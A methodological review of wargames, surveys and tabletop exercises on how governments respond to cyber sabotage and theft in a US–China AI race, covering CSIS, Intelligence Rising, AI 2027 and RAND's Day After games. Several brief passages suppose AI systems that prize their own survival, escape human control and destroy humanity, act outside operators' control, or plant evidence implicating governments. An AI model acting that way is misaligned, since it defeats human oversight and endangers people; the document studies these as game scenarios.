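Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer an "offramp", a way to act without using military force. Their example is June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States replied with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. In a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the US government, Fischerkeller objects that this claim is an extrapolation, because none of the studies was designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. In the surveys, participants said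 what Green should do, but nobody responded as Purple. The surveys are good evidence that people choose a mild cyber action when they have one, but they don't show whether the other side would see it as mild. The Iranian case did involve a real opponent, but Iran has no nuclear weapons and is much weaker than the United States.

### The same damage by different means

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied how Americans want to respond when they are attacked. In a 2019 experiment, they looked for "escalation firebreaks", named after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires. Such a firebreak would keep a conflict fought through computer networks from turning into one fought with bombs. If people judge an attack only by the damage it does, no such firebreak exists.

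Slides from a talk by Schneider, posted by the research firm NSI (2018), describe the design. In each scenario, an adversary uses a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon against an American power plant, causing economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. The nine scenarios cover every combination, including unlikely ones such as a cyberattack that causes fallout. This let the researchers compare people who had read about the same damage from different weapons.

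In an experiment by Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to support a military response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack with the same consequences. They report in a summary on Good Authority, a political science site, that respondents were reluctant to use force even after a cyberattack that killed thousands. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* cites the experiment as showing that this holds even when people consider the attacks comparable in magnitude, so the difference isn't simply due to people assuming that cyberattacks do less harm.

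This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that victims respond with more restraint to cyberattacks than to other attacks, because it holds damage constant. The scenario closest to a ruined training run is a cyberattack that causes only economic damage. The match is loose, because most people can imagine what losing a power plant would mean, while few outside the AI industry would feel the loss of a training run.

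It is still unclear why the type of weapon matters. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty*, which examines whether covertness makes a difference, cites research that found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. That finding counts against Schneider's idea that cyberattacks lack the emotional impact of physical ones, at least for ordinary people. If doubt about the attacker's identity causes the restraint instead, the restraint could disappear once the victim has proof of who attacked.

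Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to measure how much each one influences people's answers. The public supported retaliation in kind against cyberattacks and wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved the same response as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

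That finding weakens the argument that sabotage of an AI project is fairly safe because nobody dies. A $2 billion data center of the kind Gladstone AI described is in the range that Leal and Musgrave's respondents treated like a loss of life. Their results are compatible with the firebreak, since people can want a strong response to a very costly cyberattack and a still stronger one to a bombing.

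Support for retaliation also falls as the government becomes less certain who carried out an attack, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). The political scientist Ryan Shandler and his colleagues surveyed 2,025 people, asking them to choose between scenarios such as one in which intelligence agencies were 70% sure that China had attacked the United States and one in which they were 40% sure the attacker was the United Kingdom.

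### What public opinion can show about leaders

The people who answered these surveys would not decide how their country responds, but researchers study them because leaders who expect to face voters have reason to care what voters think. Hedgecock and Sukin cite work suggesting that public support for a conflict can encourage a government to fight and that public opposition can hold it back. The survey results also resemble what officials did in the older Naval War College games, where no American team retaliated for a cyberattack. Because ordinary people and experienced officials leaned the same way in very different formats, the result is less likely to be an accident of one format.

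Surveys are still a poor guide to a decision that the public might never hear about. An AI company whose training run failed would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government could retaliate in secret. Respondents also answered in a few minutes with little information and nothing at stake, whereas a president would have intelligence agencies and military advisers and would be thinking about the rival's next move.

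The surveys are best at measuring how strongly voters would demand a response. Weak demand makes it easier for a president to hold back, but the surveys cannot show whether the president would want to. A government that fears losing a race to AGI could retaliate without pressure from voters.

### A rival's military AI

A rival's AI might push players towards war even if cyberattacks alone do not reliably do so. In early 2023 Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, held two tabletop exercises to find out how knowledge of a rival's military AI affects a crisis. The 29 participants, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green, which had to protect a small ally called Orange from Purple, a nuclear-armed rival.

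The organizers randomly split the players into groups in separate rooms and gave them packets that were identical except for the intelligence on Purple. One packet described how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other left this unknown. The designers had scripted Purple's moves to escalate the crisis over three rounds, from a diplomatic standoff to a limited missile attack on Orange and then to large strikes on both allies. In the first round, players chose three actions each from a menu of 24. In the later rounds, they recommended a military response and which part of Purple's "battle network" to attack, meaning the sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems and weapons that its forces use to fight.

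CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that how much players knew about Purple's AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military action alone in the first round. The groups did not differ significantly in the total severity of their first-round choices, the parts of the network they wanted to attack, or their estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

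With about 15 people on each side, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 50 percentage points or more, such as 75% of one group and 25% of the other choosing an action, so it would miss most real effects. The players in each room also talked to each other, so their choices were not fully independent.

One comparison produced a significant difference. After the large strikes in the third round, players who knew about Purple's AI recommended limited attacks, while players who did not know recommended a stronger conventional response, which some of them called escalating to de-escalate. That could matter in an AI race, where each government would be guessing how advanced the other's AI was. But *Algorithmic Stability* reports at least six comparisons. If none of the effects was real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would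 look significant.

The players' discussions are more informative about sabotage than the statistics are. Players who did not know about Purple's AI debated using cyber operations to weaken its forces but preferred a physical strike, because it was quick, visible and easy to limit to a few targets. Players who knew about the AI worried that hitting large data hubs, which often share a site with energy and telecommunications equipment, might kill civilians and drive Purple to retaliate harder. They were more interested in confusing the software that informs Purple's leaders. Both groups were playing out a war in which fighting had already begun, when visibility is an advantage. A state that wanted to slow a rival in peacetime would probably want its sabotage to go unnoticed.

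The exercises are a weak guide to an AI race because Purple's AI was already in service. Such AI affects how well a rival fights today, and players can weigh it against their own forces much as they would a new missile. A rival about to gain a lasting lead poses a different problem, since its opponents may expect to be weaker every month they wait, with no chance to recover later. Purple's AI did not improve during the game, and Green had no way to stop it from improving. The players' choices show that experienced officials do not change their approach to a crisis merely because the other side uses AI. But their instructions were to protect Orange and avoid a wider war, so they had no reason to consider a preventive attack on an AI laboratory.

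### Victims unsure who attacked them

Unlike the experiments described so far, three CSIS games put teams playing senior officials through a large cyberattack on their own country and recorded the argument that followed. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes the games, in which senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the US cabinet advising the president. Each game involved a different adversary and ended with the question "Are we at war?"

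| Likely attacker | Cyberattack on the United States | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackouts in major cities in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water supply in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Uncertainty about who was behind the attacks slowed players down in the games about Russia and China. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against." In the Russian game, one security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Russia before the evidence was in, because a delay might invite another attack. Others doubted that allies would support retaliation without proof. Attribution is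 also a problem in RAND's exercises on AI crises.

Players in the Chinese game worried less about attribution, although the evidence from the water plant was almost as weak. China was blockading Taiwan at the time, so it had an obvious motive. A sabotaged AI company in the United States would also have an obvious suspect, so uncertainty about who was responsible might protect an attacker in an AI race less than it protected Russia here, unless the victim mistook the damage for an ordinary fault.

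Players in the Iranian game immediately demanded military action, a clear exception to the pattern of passive victims. They used the word "kinetic" 20 times, compared with 6 in the Chinese game and 2 in the Russian one, and some proposed sinking the Iranian navy or overthrowing the government. The game does not show which feature of the scenario caused this response, because the Iranian attack killed the most people, had the clearest culprit and came from the weakest opponent. Harding and her colleagues want to run 30 to 40 more games to separate these causes. There were also too few votes on war to rank the scenarios, since six of ten and eight of nine could easily differ by chance.

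Players in all three games thought the United States should at least retaliate in cyberspace, but doubted that this would be enough. Those playing intelligence and cyber chiefs warned that a cyberattack on Russia would take weeks to prepare. Another player thought Russians were used to failing infrastructure and would barely notice. Some wanted a response the public could see, which a covert operation cannot provide. These objections limit the evidence that cyber options draw players away from force. Participants in the Green and Purple experiments could pick a ready-made cyber action from a list, while the mock cabinet learned that it had none ready.

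Harding and her colleagues assume that a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago would clearly be an act of war, and contrast this with their players' confusion. They ran no game with a bomb, so Kreps and Schneider's experiment is better evidence for the comparison. The CSIS games add examples of what officials argue about when the means of attack is unfamiliar. Players struggled to define a proportional response, and in the Russian game they disagreed about whether deaths caused indirectly by a blackout counted as an attack on American lives. Players judging a ruined training run would have even less to compare it with.

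### Members of Congress against an AI agent

On July 21, 2026, CSIS held an exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives defended the country against Red Kraken, an AI agent playing Beijing. Red Kraken drew on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Republican and Democratic members of the committees on homeland security and on competition with China took part, with their staff. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, told the others that cyber "is always going to be a leader in any kinetic war". In most of the older Naval War College games, officials had used kinetic attacks first.

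In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces had effectively cut off Taiwan during a military exercise, and American intelligence saw preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that would carry US troops and supplies. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and sensors. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

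In the first of three moves in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the Americans spread their defenses widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, while the agent attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and services that connect shippers with the military. In the third, the agent tried to corrupt the data used by undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo. That move is the closest any exercise in this group comes to sabotage of an AI project, although the tools were for moving freight and the aim was to delay an army.

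The agent adapted to the Americans' choices, which gave it a large advantage under these rules. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who knew this could put five on each of four targets and win all four. The result is some evidence that defending everything is difficult, but much of it is due to the order of play.

Nobody compared the agent's choices with those of Chinese officials, so the exercise could not demonstrate how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, although CSIS claims it did. An agent built from records of past cyberattacks is also likely to favor cyberattacks, and its tokens allowed few other actions. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of how often the real Chinese government would choose sabotage.

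The lawmakers' side of the exercise might have been more useful for judging how victims respond. They had to decide which networks to protect and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. But reporters had to leave before play began so that members could speak freely, and CSIS's account covers only how the Americans allocated their defenses, not whether anyone proposed to retaliate.

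## Intelligence Rising and other role-played AI races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Its players lead governments and technology companies that compete to build a transformative system, and they can hack or sabotage each other on the way. In the crisis games and experiments, by contrast, players mostly fought over territory, and AI was at most one of the tools of war. Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and the computer scientist James Fox helped design Intelligence Rising and have run it dozens of times. Cyber operations feature heavily in the patterns they have described, but they have published very few counts.

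### How the game works

The game began in 2017 as a free-form exercise at two research centers in Oxford and Cambridge. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, while a facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator. They tried espionage and interference with digital systems and the specialised hardware that AI needs. Players thought of these moves, which are close to sabotage, before the designers had written rules for cyber power. Nobody recorded how often they tried them or whether the targets were AI developers.

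The designers began adding rules in 2019. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on the version that followed in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. Most teams have two or three members. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

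Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two "policy actions", which can be anything it can describe, from a treaty to a cyberattack. Each team also divides its research capacity, which represents staff, data and computing power, among AI projects. A team can keep its actions, its research allocation or both secret. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results at once, dealing privately with the secret ones.

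Research follows a technology tree, which shows the technologies a team must develop before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, teams can attempt "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI. The designers define it as AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

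In the 2019 rules, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it assigned to a project. If a project succeeded when any die showed a six, a company with six units of talent would have a 67% chance of success that turn. A rival that removed half of those units would cut the chance to 42%. Under rules like these, sabotage makes a delay more likely but cannot guarantee one.

Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power, which the facilitator uses to judge policy actions. A team can raise its cyber power by developing technologies on the tree, such as AI that finds software flaws automatically.

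Hostile moves harm everyone. The facilitator scores global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the designers' example, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of hostile acts between the United States and China. A team that deploys transformative AI must roll dice to see whether it is safe, so an attacker that pushes a rival into deploying early may lose along with everyone else.

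### A cyberattack on Alphabet's project

To illustrate the kind of move players make, Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which China and Tencent attack Alphabet because it is trying to build transformative AI. The example does not come from the record of a particular session. The rules describe how such a move would unfold.

The attackers first need to know what Alphabet is doing, which they may learn from its published research or by hacking its systems. In the negotiation phase, the Chinese government and Tencent agree on a joint cyber operation. Each has only two policy actions per turn, so they give up something else, such as recruiting researchers or negotiating a treaty.

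Alphabet must choose its actions before it learns of the attack. If it expected one, it may have used an action to combine its cyber power with the US government's. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power and rolls dice. The attack can succeed even if the defenders' combined power matches the attackers'.

The operation could either halt Alphabet's research or position the attackers to copy the technology if Alphabet succeeds. These aims conflict, since a halted project will produce nothing worth copying, so the attackers may prefer to wait inside Alphabet's network and decide later. Anyone counting acts of sabotage would have to decide whether to include that wait. In another of the designers' examples, the US government attacks a secret Tencent project with Microsoft's help, so such moves in the game are not limited to China.

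Long turns may exaggerate what sabotage can achieve. If an attack stops a project for one turn, the victim loses about two years, far more than the weeks or months that critics of sabotage expect from a damaged training run. The facilitator can instead rule that the attack only reduced the victim's research capacity. This decision is made on the spot and greatly affects the result.

### What the facilitators saw

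Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had not facilitated any of the games, asked each of the three to write down recurring strategies and then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

Early in a game, teams widely used cyber power to spy on each other. Governments did this more than companies, but companies did it often too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count both stealing intellectual property and sabotaging research as espionage, so it is unclear from their account how common sabotage was. Some teams also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

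Cyber power often decided the late game. Occasionally, a team with a large cyber advantage won before anyone had built transformative AI. More often, the team with more cyber power copied the leader's AI research and caught up immediately. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in cyber power while the other led in AI research, which gave the first bloc a motive and the means to copy the other's work.

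Such a theft makes disaster more likely under the rules, because each team that deploys transformative AI rolls separately for safety and the game ends in disaster if any system is unsafe. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe only 49% of the time. A theft that restores the balance between rivals can be worse for everyone than leaving one side ahead.

The pattern closest to sabotage appears under the heading "Bad losers". In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. This includes both cyber and military attacks. Attackers sometimes had motives other than fear of domination. When the leading companies ignored safety, a rival government sometimes used physical force against them because it took the danger more seriously or feared for its national security. Players acting for China did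 this more often when the race had narrowed to two American companies.

| Event | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or secret algorithms | Among the most common events |
| Attack of any kind by the side running second | "Quite a few games" |
| Cyber power ends the game before anyone builds transformative AI | Not frequent |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to gain computing power | Around a third of the most recent games |
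| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The table gives a rough fraction for only one hostile act, an invasion. China's capture of the factories set back American and other Western companies by cutting their supply of chips. Players who wanted to change the course of the race therefore sometimes used force instead of cyber operations, though seizing factories, unlike sabotage, also lets the attacker use them.

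The facilitators also noticed that many players seemed to think a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one. Yet a build-up of cyber power could destabilize the game more than a build-up of military power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this is because governments usually build up their forces in public, while teams can build up cyber power through secret actions. A government that discovers a rival's cyber strength only in the last turn has far less time to negotiate or arm itself than one that can see a rival's army growing.

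These observations support the claim that states use cyberattacks readily, at least when players think they are racing for a decisive lead. In the Naval War College games of 2011–2016, by contrast, most American teams refused to launch cyberattacks until after conventional strikes. The prospect of transformative AI may not be the reason for this difference, because the two sets of games also had different players and rules.

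### How teams responded to an attack

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say less about how victims behaved, but they describe several responses to a team stealing AI secrets at the very end of the game and suddenly changing who is ahead. In some games, the rivals escalated with cyberattacks or military force. In others, the shock led the two blocs to negotiate. Sometimes no team responded, and both blocs tried to deploy transformative AI.

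This is weak evidence that a victim of sabotage would do nothing. The victim of a theft can carry on with its research, but when sabotage stops a project, the company's government has to choose between accepting defeat and responding. The end of the game also distorts this choice, because players who know the session is nearly over have no later turns in which to suffer retaliation or benefit from a reputation for restraint.

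Teams often stole secrets without the owner's knowledge, so some victims learned of the theft too late to respond. The facilitators recall players who discovered only late in the game that they had lost everything they had worked for.

In one of the designers' examples, China blocks chip exports from Taiwan, which slows American companies. The United States responds in a way that lowers global stability, but the two sides contain the crisis. The facilitators observed that disruptions like this slowed AI progress without stopping it, and that they made teams trust each other less.

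Agreements did not reliably prevent attacks. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop transformative AI together, the facilitator sometimes privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Hasty late deals often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. The facilitators found that war never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers and safety research and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy their systems quickly.

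Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that stolen AI secrets are among the most likely triggers of conventional or even nuclear war late in a race. Their conclusion concerns theft, which harms the victim less than sabotage does. It fits poorly with the older Naval War College games, in which American teams were passive. But the facilitators have not published how many thefts led to war and how many did not, so readers cannot tell whether war was a common response or just the most memorable one.

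### Why "quite a few" is not a rate

A facilitator might describe either 5 of 43 games (12%) or 20 (47%) as "quite a few". The wording also varies between accounts of the same games. The summary of an earlier version of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes races as often producing rival blocs in which the loser uses military action. Axios reported that governments falling behind sometimes do so. "Quite a few", "often" and "sometimes" are not measurements, and they don't separate cyberattacks from missile strikes.

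The facilitators had a form for recording each game's main events and ranking eleven themes, including military action and cyber operations, but they filled it in for only 17 of the 43 games (40%). They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. For many of the others they relied on memory, and people remember a cyberattack that ruined a player's plans better than uneventful regulation. The article does not give totals from the forms.

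Counting how many of those 17 games had a recorded attack by the trailing side would help, but the estimated rate would still be imprecise. If 8 of them did, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 72%, even if the games were a random sample. They probably weren't, since facilitators chose which games to document.

The sample of players was also unusual. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risks. Another 19 were for university courses, training courses or student groups, and four were for AI companies. The published breakdown lists no government bodies as clients, although it puts three games under "other". At least 39 games included some people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, which helps with technical realism. But people who believe that AGI will decide the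 future have more reason to sabotage a rival than officials who doubt it.

Most players were also guessing how China would behave. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, and eight were entirely online. Players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators found that many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders, though they were not sure that the comfortable players were more accurate. A Chinese team's attack on Alphabet therefore reflects what Western players interested in AI expect Beijing to do.

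### How the rules and facilitators could favor cyber moves

Several rules make cyber operations attractive. Players see a cyber power score from the start, and raising it helps them win. A player with a high score may then look for a way to use it. Players can also act in secret. The older Naval War College games also allowed cyber operations, but players did not compete for a cyber score.

Some rules may also create the imbalance that tempts the side that is behind to steal research. American companies start with an advantage in talent. In one example from the designers, China nationalizes the technology company Baidu and gains a decisive lead in cyber power, whereas an American attempt to take over a company must pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts. When a game gives one side better researchers and makes it easier for the other to gain cyber power, players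 will often steal research. The real balance may be similar, but the games can't be evidence for it.

The early instructions to players could also have made unusual moves more common. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. If four teams each took two policy actions per turn for four turns and followed this advice, about three of their 32 choices would be deliberately unlikely. Players could then commit one act of sabotage per game even if they thought real governments would almost never do it.

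The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the article about them. They also compared notes throughout, so their observations were not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They left out games with the newer "policy tree", which offers players ways to govern advanced AI. The patterns therefore come from games in which players had to invent their own regulations, which government teams often struggled to do. Players with a good list of policies might have attacked less, or just as often once they fell behind.

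Intelligence Rising's main aim is to teach players about the dangers of an AI race. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, Gruetzemacher hopes that players leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. According to the article, the rules also reflect the designers' belief that dangerous AI will arrive early. A facilitator who shares that belief may be more willing to let a cyberattack set off a catastrophe than to rule that engineers quickly fixed the damage.

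TIME's reporter watched a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, and described no sabotage. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The teams kept racing and neglected safety, and a model that one team deployed in 2027 escaped human control and wiped out humanity. A government that controls a rival's supplies can try to slow the rival openly, as the American team did, and may then have less need of hackers, though one session is not enough to show that sabotage is rare.

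Some research also supports taking role-play seriously. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted the decisions in real conflicts very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflicts with each other did much better. The researchers could check these predictions against what had happened, but nobody can yet do that for a race to AGI. The groups' success also depended on having roles that resembled the real parties, which is hardest to achieve for the Chinese leadership.

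Players in Intelligence Rising chose their actions freely, without a menu that included sabotage. The three facilitators ran most of their games separately, yet all saw enough hostile cyber operations to list them as a recurring theme. The games are therefore good evidence that people in an AI race think of attacking a rival's project without much prompting, but not of how often governments would do it.

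### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a tabletop exercise about a much faster race. Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, describes a session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played roles including a US president, the president's chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the project ran the session in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months.

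Adler played the AI itself, which became more capable every round. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was that it should choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. Teams in Intelligence Rising play only governments and companies. An AI with its own goals complicates sabotage, because it could carry out an attack for its own reasons or leave evidence that pointed to a rival government. The format allows this, but Adler's account mentions no sabotage.

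Physical attacks have occurred in at least one other session. A player recalled that conventional missiles destroyed data centers holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month's output from its chip factories was larger relative to the computing power that remained. In reality, an attack meant to slow one race could start another over the factories. This is one player's memory of one game, so it doesn't show how often players choose such strikes or whether they try cyber sabotage first.

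The exercises are not an independent check on the project's forecasts, because they use the same pace of AI progress. In Adler's session, AI improved as fast as the project had predicted in its best-known publication, which the organizers had written using earlier exercises. If both feature a desperate China, that may be because they share assumptions about how quickly China would run out of time.

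### Theft and retaliation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the United States slows down.

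In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind by mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its spies plan to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. They think they can probably do it only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Chinese leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being locked out.

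The scenario's numbers are enough for a rough version of this calculation. Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%. Its successor, Agent-2, later triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, a gain of 200%. If China could benefit as much as OpenBrain, and a few months' delay did it no harm, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the later theft had more than about a 25% chance of success. China has fewer chips and would lose ground in the race by waiting, so the real threshold would be higher. A saboteur faces a similar choice, because an attack also reveals how the attacker got into the network. But the saboteur may have less reason to wait, since a rival's project damages the balance of power more the longer it runs.

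In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027. The US government finds out and becomes more closely involved with OpenBrain, according to the summary. In the full story, the president also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in retaliation. They do little serious damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

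In this episode the leader tries to sabotage its rival to punish a theft, whereas many analysts imagine the trailing side sabotaging the leader. The trailing side prefers to steal, because a copy of the leader's model is more useful to it than slowing the leader down. The attempted sabotage is a more serious act than the theft, but it fails, so the story does not show how a government would respond to losing months of work.

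*AI 2027* is weaker evidence than a game of how a victim would respond, because the same people wrote both sides' decisions, whereas players in a game can surprise the organizers. The 25 exercises behind the story may have included similar retaliation, but *AI 2027* does not report how many did. A companion paper, the *Security Forecast*, forecasts how well the two companies would protect their model weights and algorithms over time. The success of the theft in the story depends on forecasts of that kind. If OpenBrain's security improved a year earlier than forecast, China might have to choose between sabotage, force and accepting defeat, a choice it does not face at that point in the story.

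## RAND's Day After exercises on AI crises

In RAND's Day After exercises, about a dozen people spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers and decide what to recommend in a crisis over advanced AI. *AI 2027* describes how the American government responds to the theft of an American company's best AI model, but its writers chose that response themselves. In one RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, many players wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system.

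### Two hours as the president's advisers

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format RAND uses for the series. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned department, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. They need no preparation, which lets RAND run the same scenario with many groups.

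Each exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The players question the expert, agree on aims and discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to judge their earlier advice with hindsight. The crises take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

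RAND adapted the format from a method its researchers had developed for other security problems. Smith and colleagues chose it because they expect the US government to develop its AI policy mainly through crises and particular incidents, rather than settle it in advance. They want to know now what officials will wish they had prepared. Notetakers therefore record which questions the players' judgments depended on, which capabilities they lacked and which plans, or "playbooks", they wanted. The goal is preparedness rather than prediction, according to Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team.

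This purpose limits what the exercises can show about sabotage. Nobody plays China, and the designers write both turns before the session begins. If a group recommends sabotaging a Chinese system, no adjudicator decides whether the attack works and no Chinese team retaliates. The players are also advising an absent president, so the notes record what advisers would recommend when they cannot see the consequences. In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, by contrast, an AI agent playing Beijing at least changed its targets in response to the Americans' defenses. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a separate game, Breakwater, to study when rivals would attack each other's AI programs.

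A fixed script may also push players towards force. A group that advises patience in the first turn usually sees the crisis get worse in the second, although its patience did not cause this. The courses of action that the staffs offer may steer players too. Between runs of the same scenario, Smith and colleagues made small changes to it and to these options to sharpen the discussion.

Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 to 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Four scenarios are most relevant to sabotage. In Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots, players had to decide what to do about a rival's AI. In Robot Insurgency and the Societal Warfare games, the players' own country came under attack, and they had trouble working out who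 was responsible.

### The Cyber Surprise scenario

RAND held six sessions of Cyber Surprise in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the scenario and the players' reactions.

The crisis begins when American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering and can analyze code, write it and repair its weaknesses. As the system comes into service, the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because China is repairing at unprecedented speed the flaws that made this access possible.

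Over the following week, cyberattacks strike American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Other attacks cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon that threatens the island's chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

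Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, either sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting whatever access to Chinese networks the United States still had. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the system, which would be espionage rather than sabotage. Neither sabotage nor theft would restore what the United States had already lost. Sabotage might stop further repairs but would not undo finished ones. A stolen copy might help American engineers repair their own networks.

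These proposals are the clearest evidence from the Day After series that people playing American officials would consider sabotaging a rival's AI. In Intelligence Rising, mostly Western players had to guess how Beijing would behave, whereas the Cyber Surprise players who wanted sabotage were acting for the United States, and some of them had held senior positions in its government. Their target was a system entering service, though, so the sessions do not show whether they would attack a training run before its result was known.

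It is also unclear from the article whether players called for sabotage before or after the wave of cyberattacks. Before the attacks, LING MAO had only made Chinese networks safer, so an American attack at that point would have been preventive, a response to losing an advantage. An attack afterwards would have been at least partly retaliation, and so evidence of how victims respond. The older Naval War College games separated these cases better because the adversary attacked in all of them.

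The article also gives no counts. "Many" players favored aggressive countermeasures, and "several" used a particular argument for them. At the standard size, six sessions would have held between 60 and 96 players, so "many" could mean 20 people or 70. Six sessions are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if all six groups had recommended sabotage, the true share of such groups that would recommend it could be as low as 61%.

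The same account gives no arguments from players who opposed sabotage. Its use of "many" and "several" implies that some players did not support it, but they may have objected, stayed silent or preferred theft. The main argument against sabotage would have been the danger of Chinese retaliation. According to the article, players who supported aggressive measures knew about that danger and thought it worth accepting.

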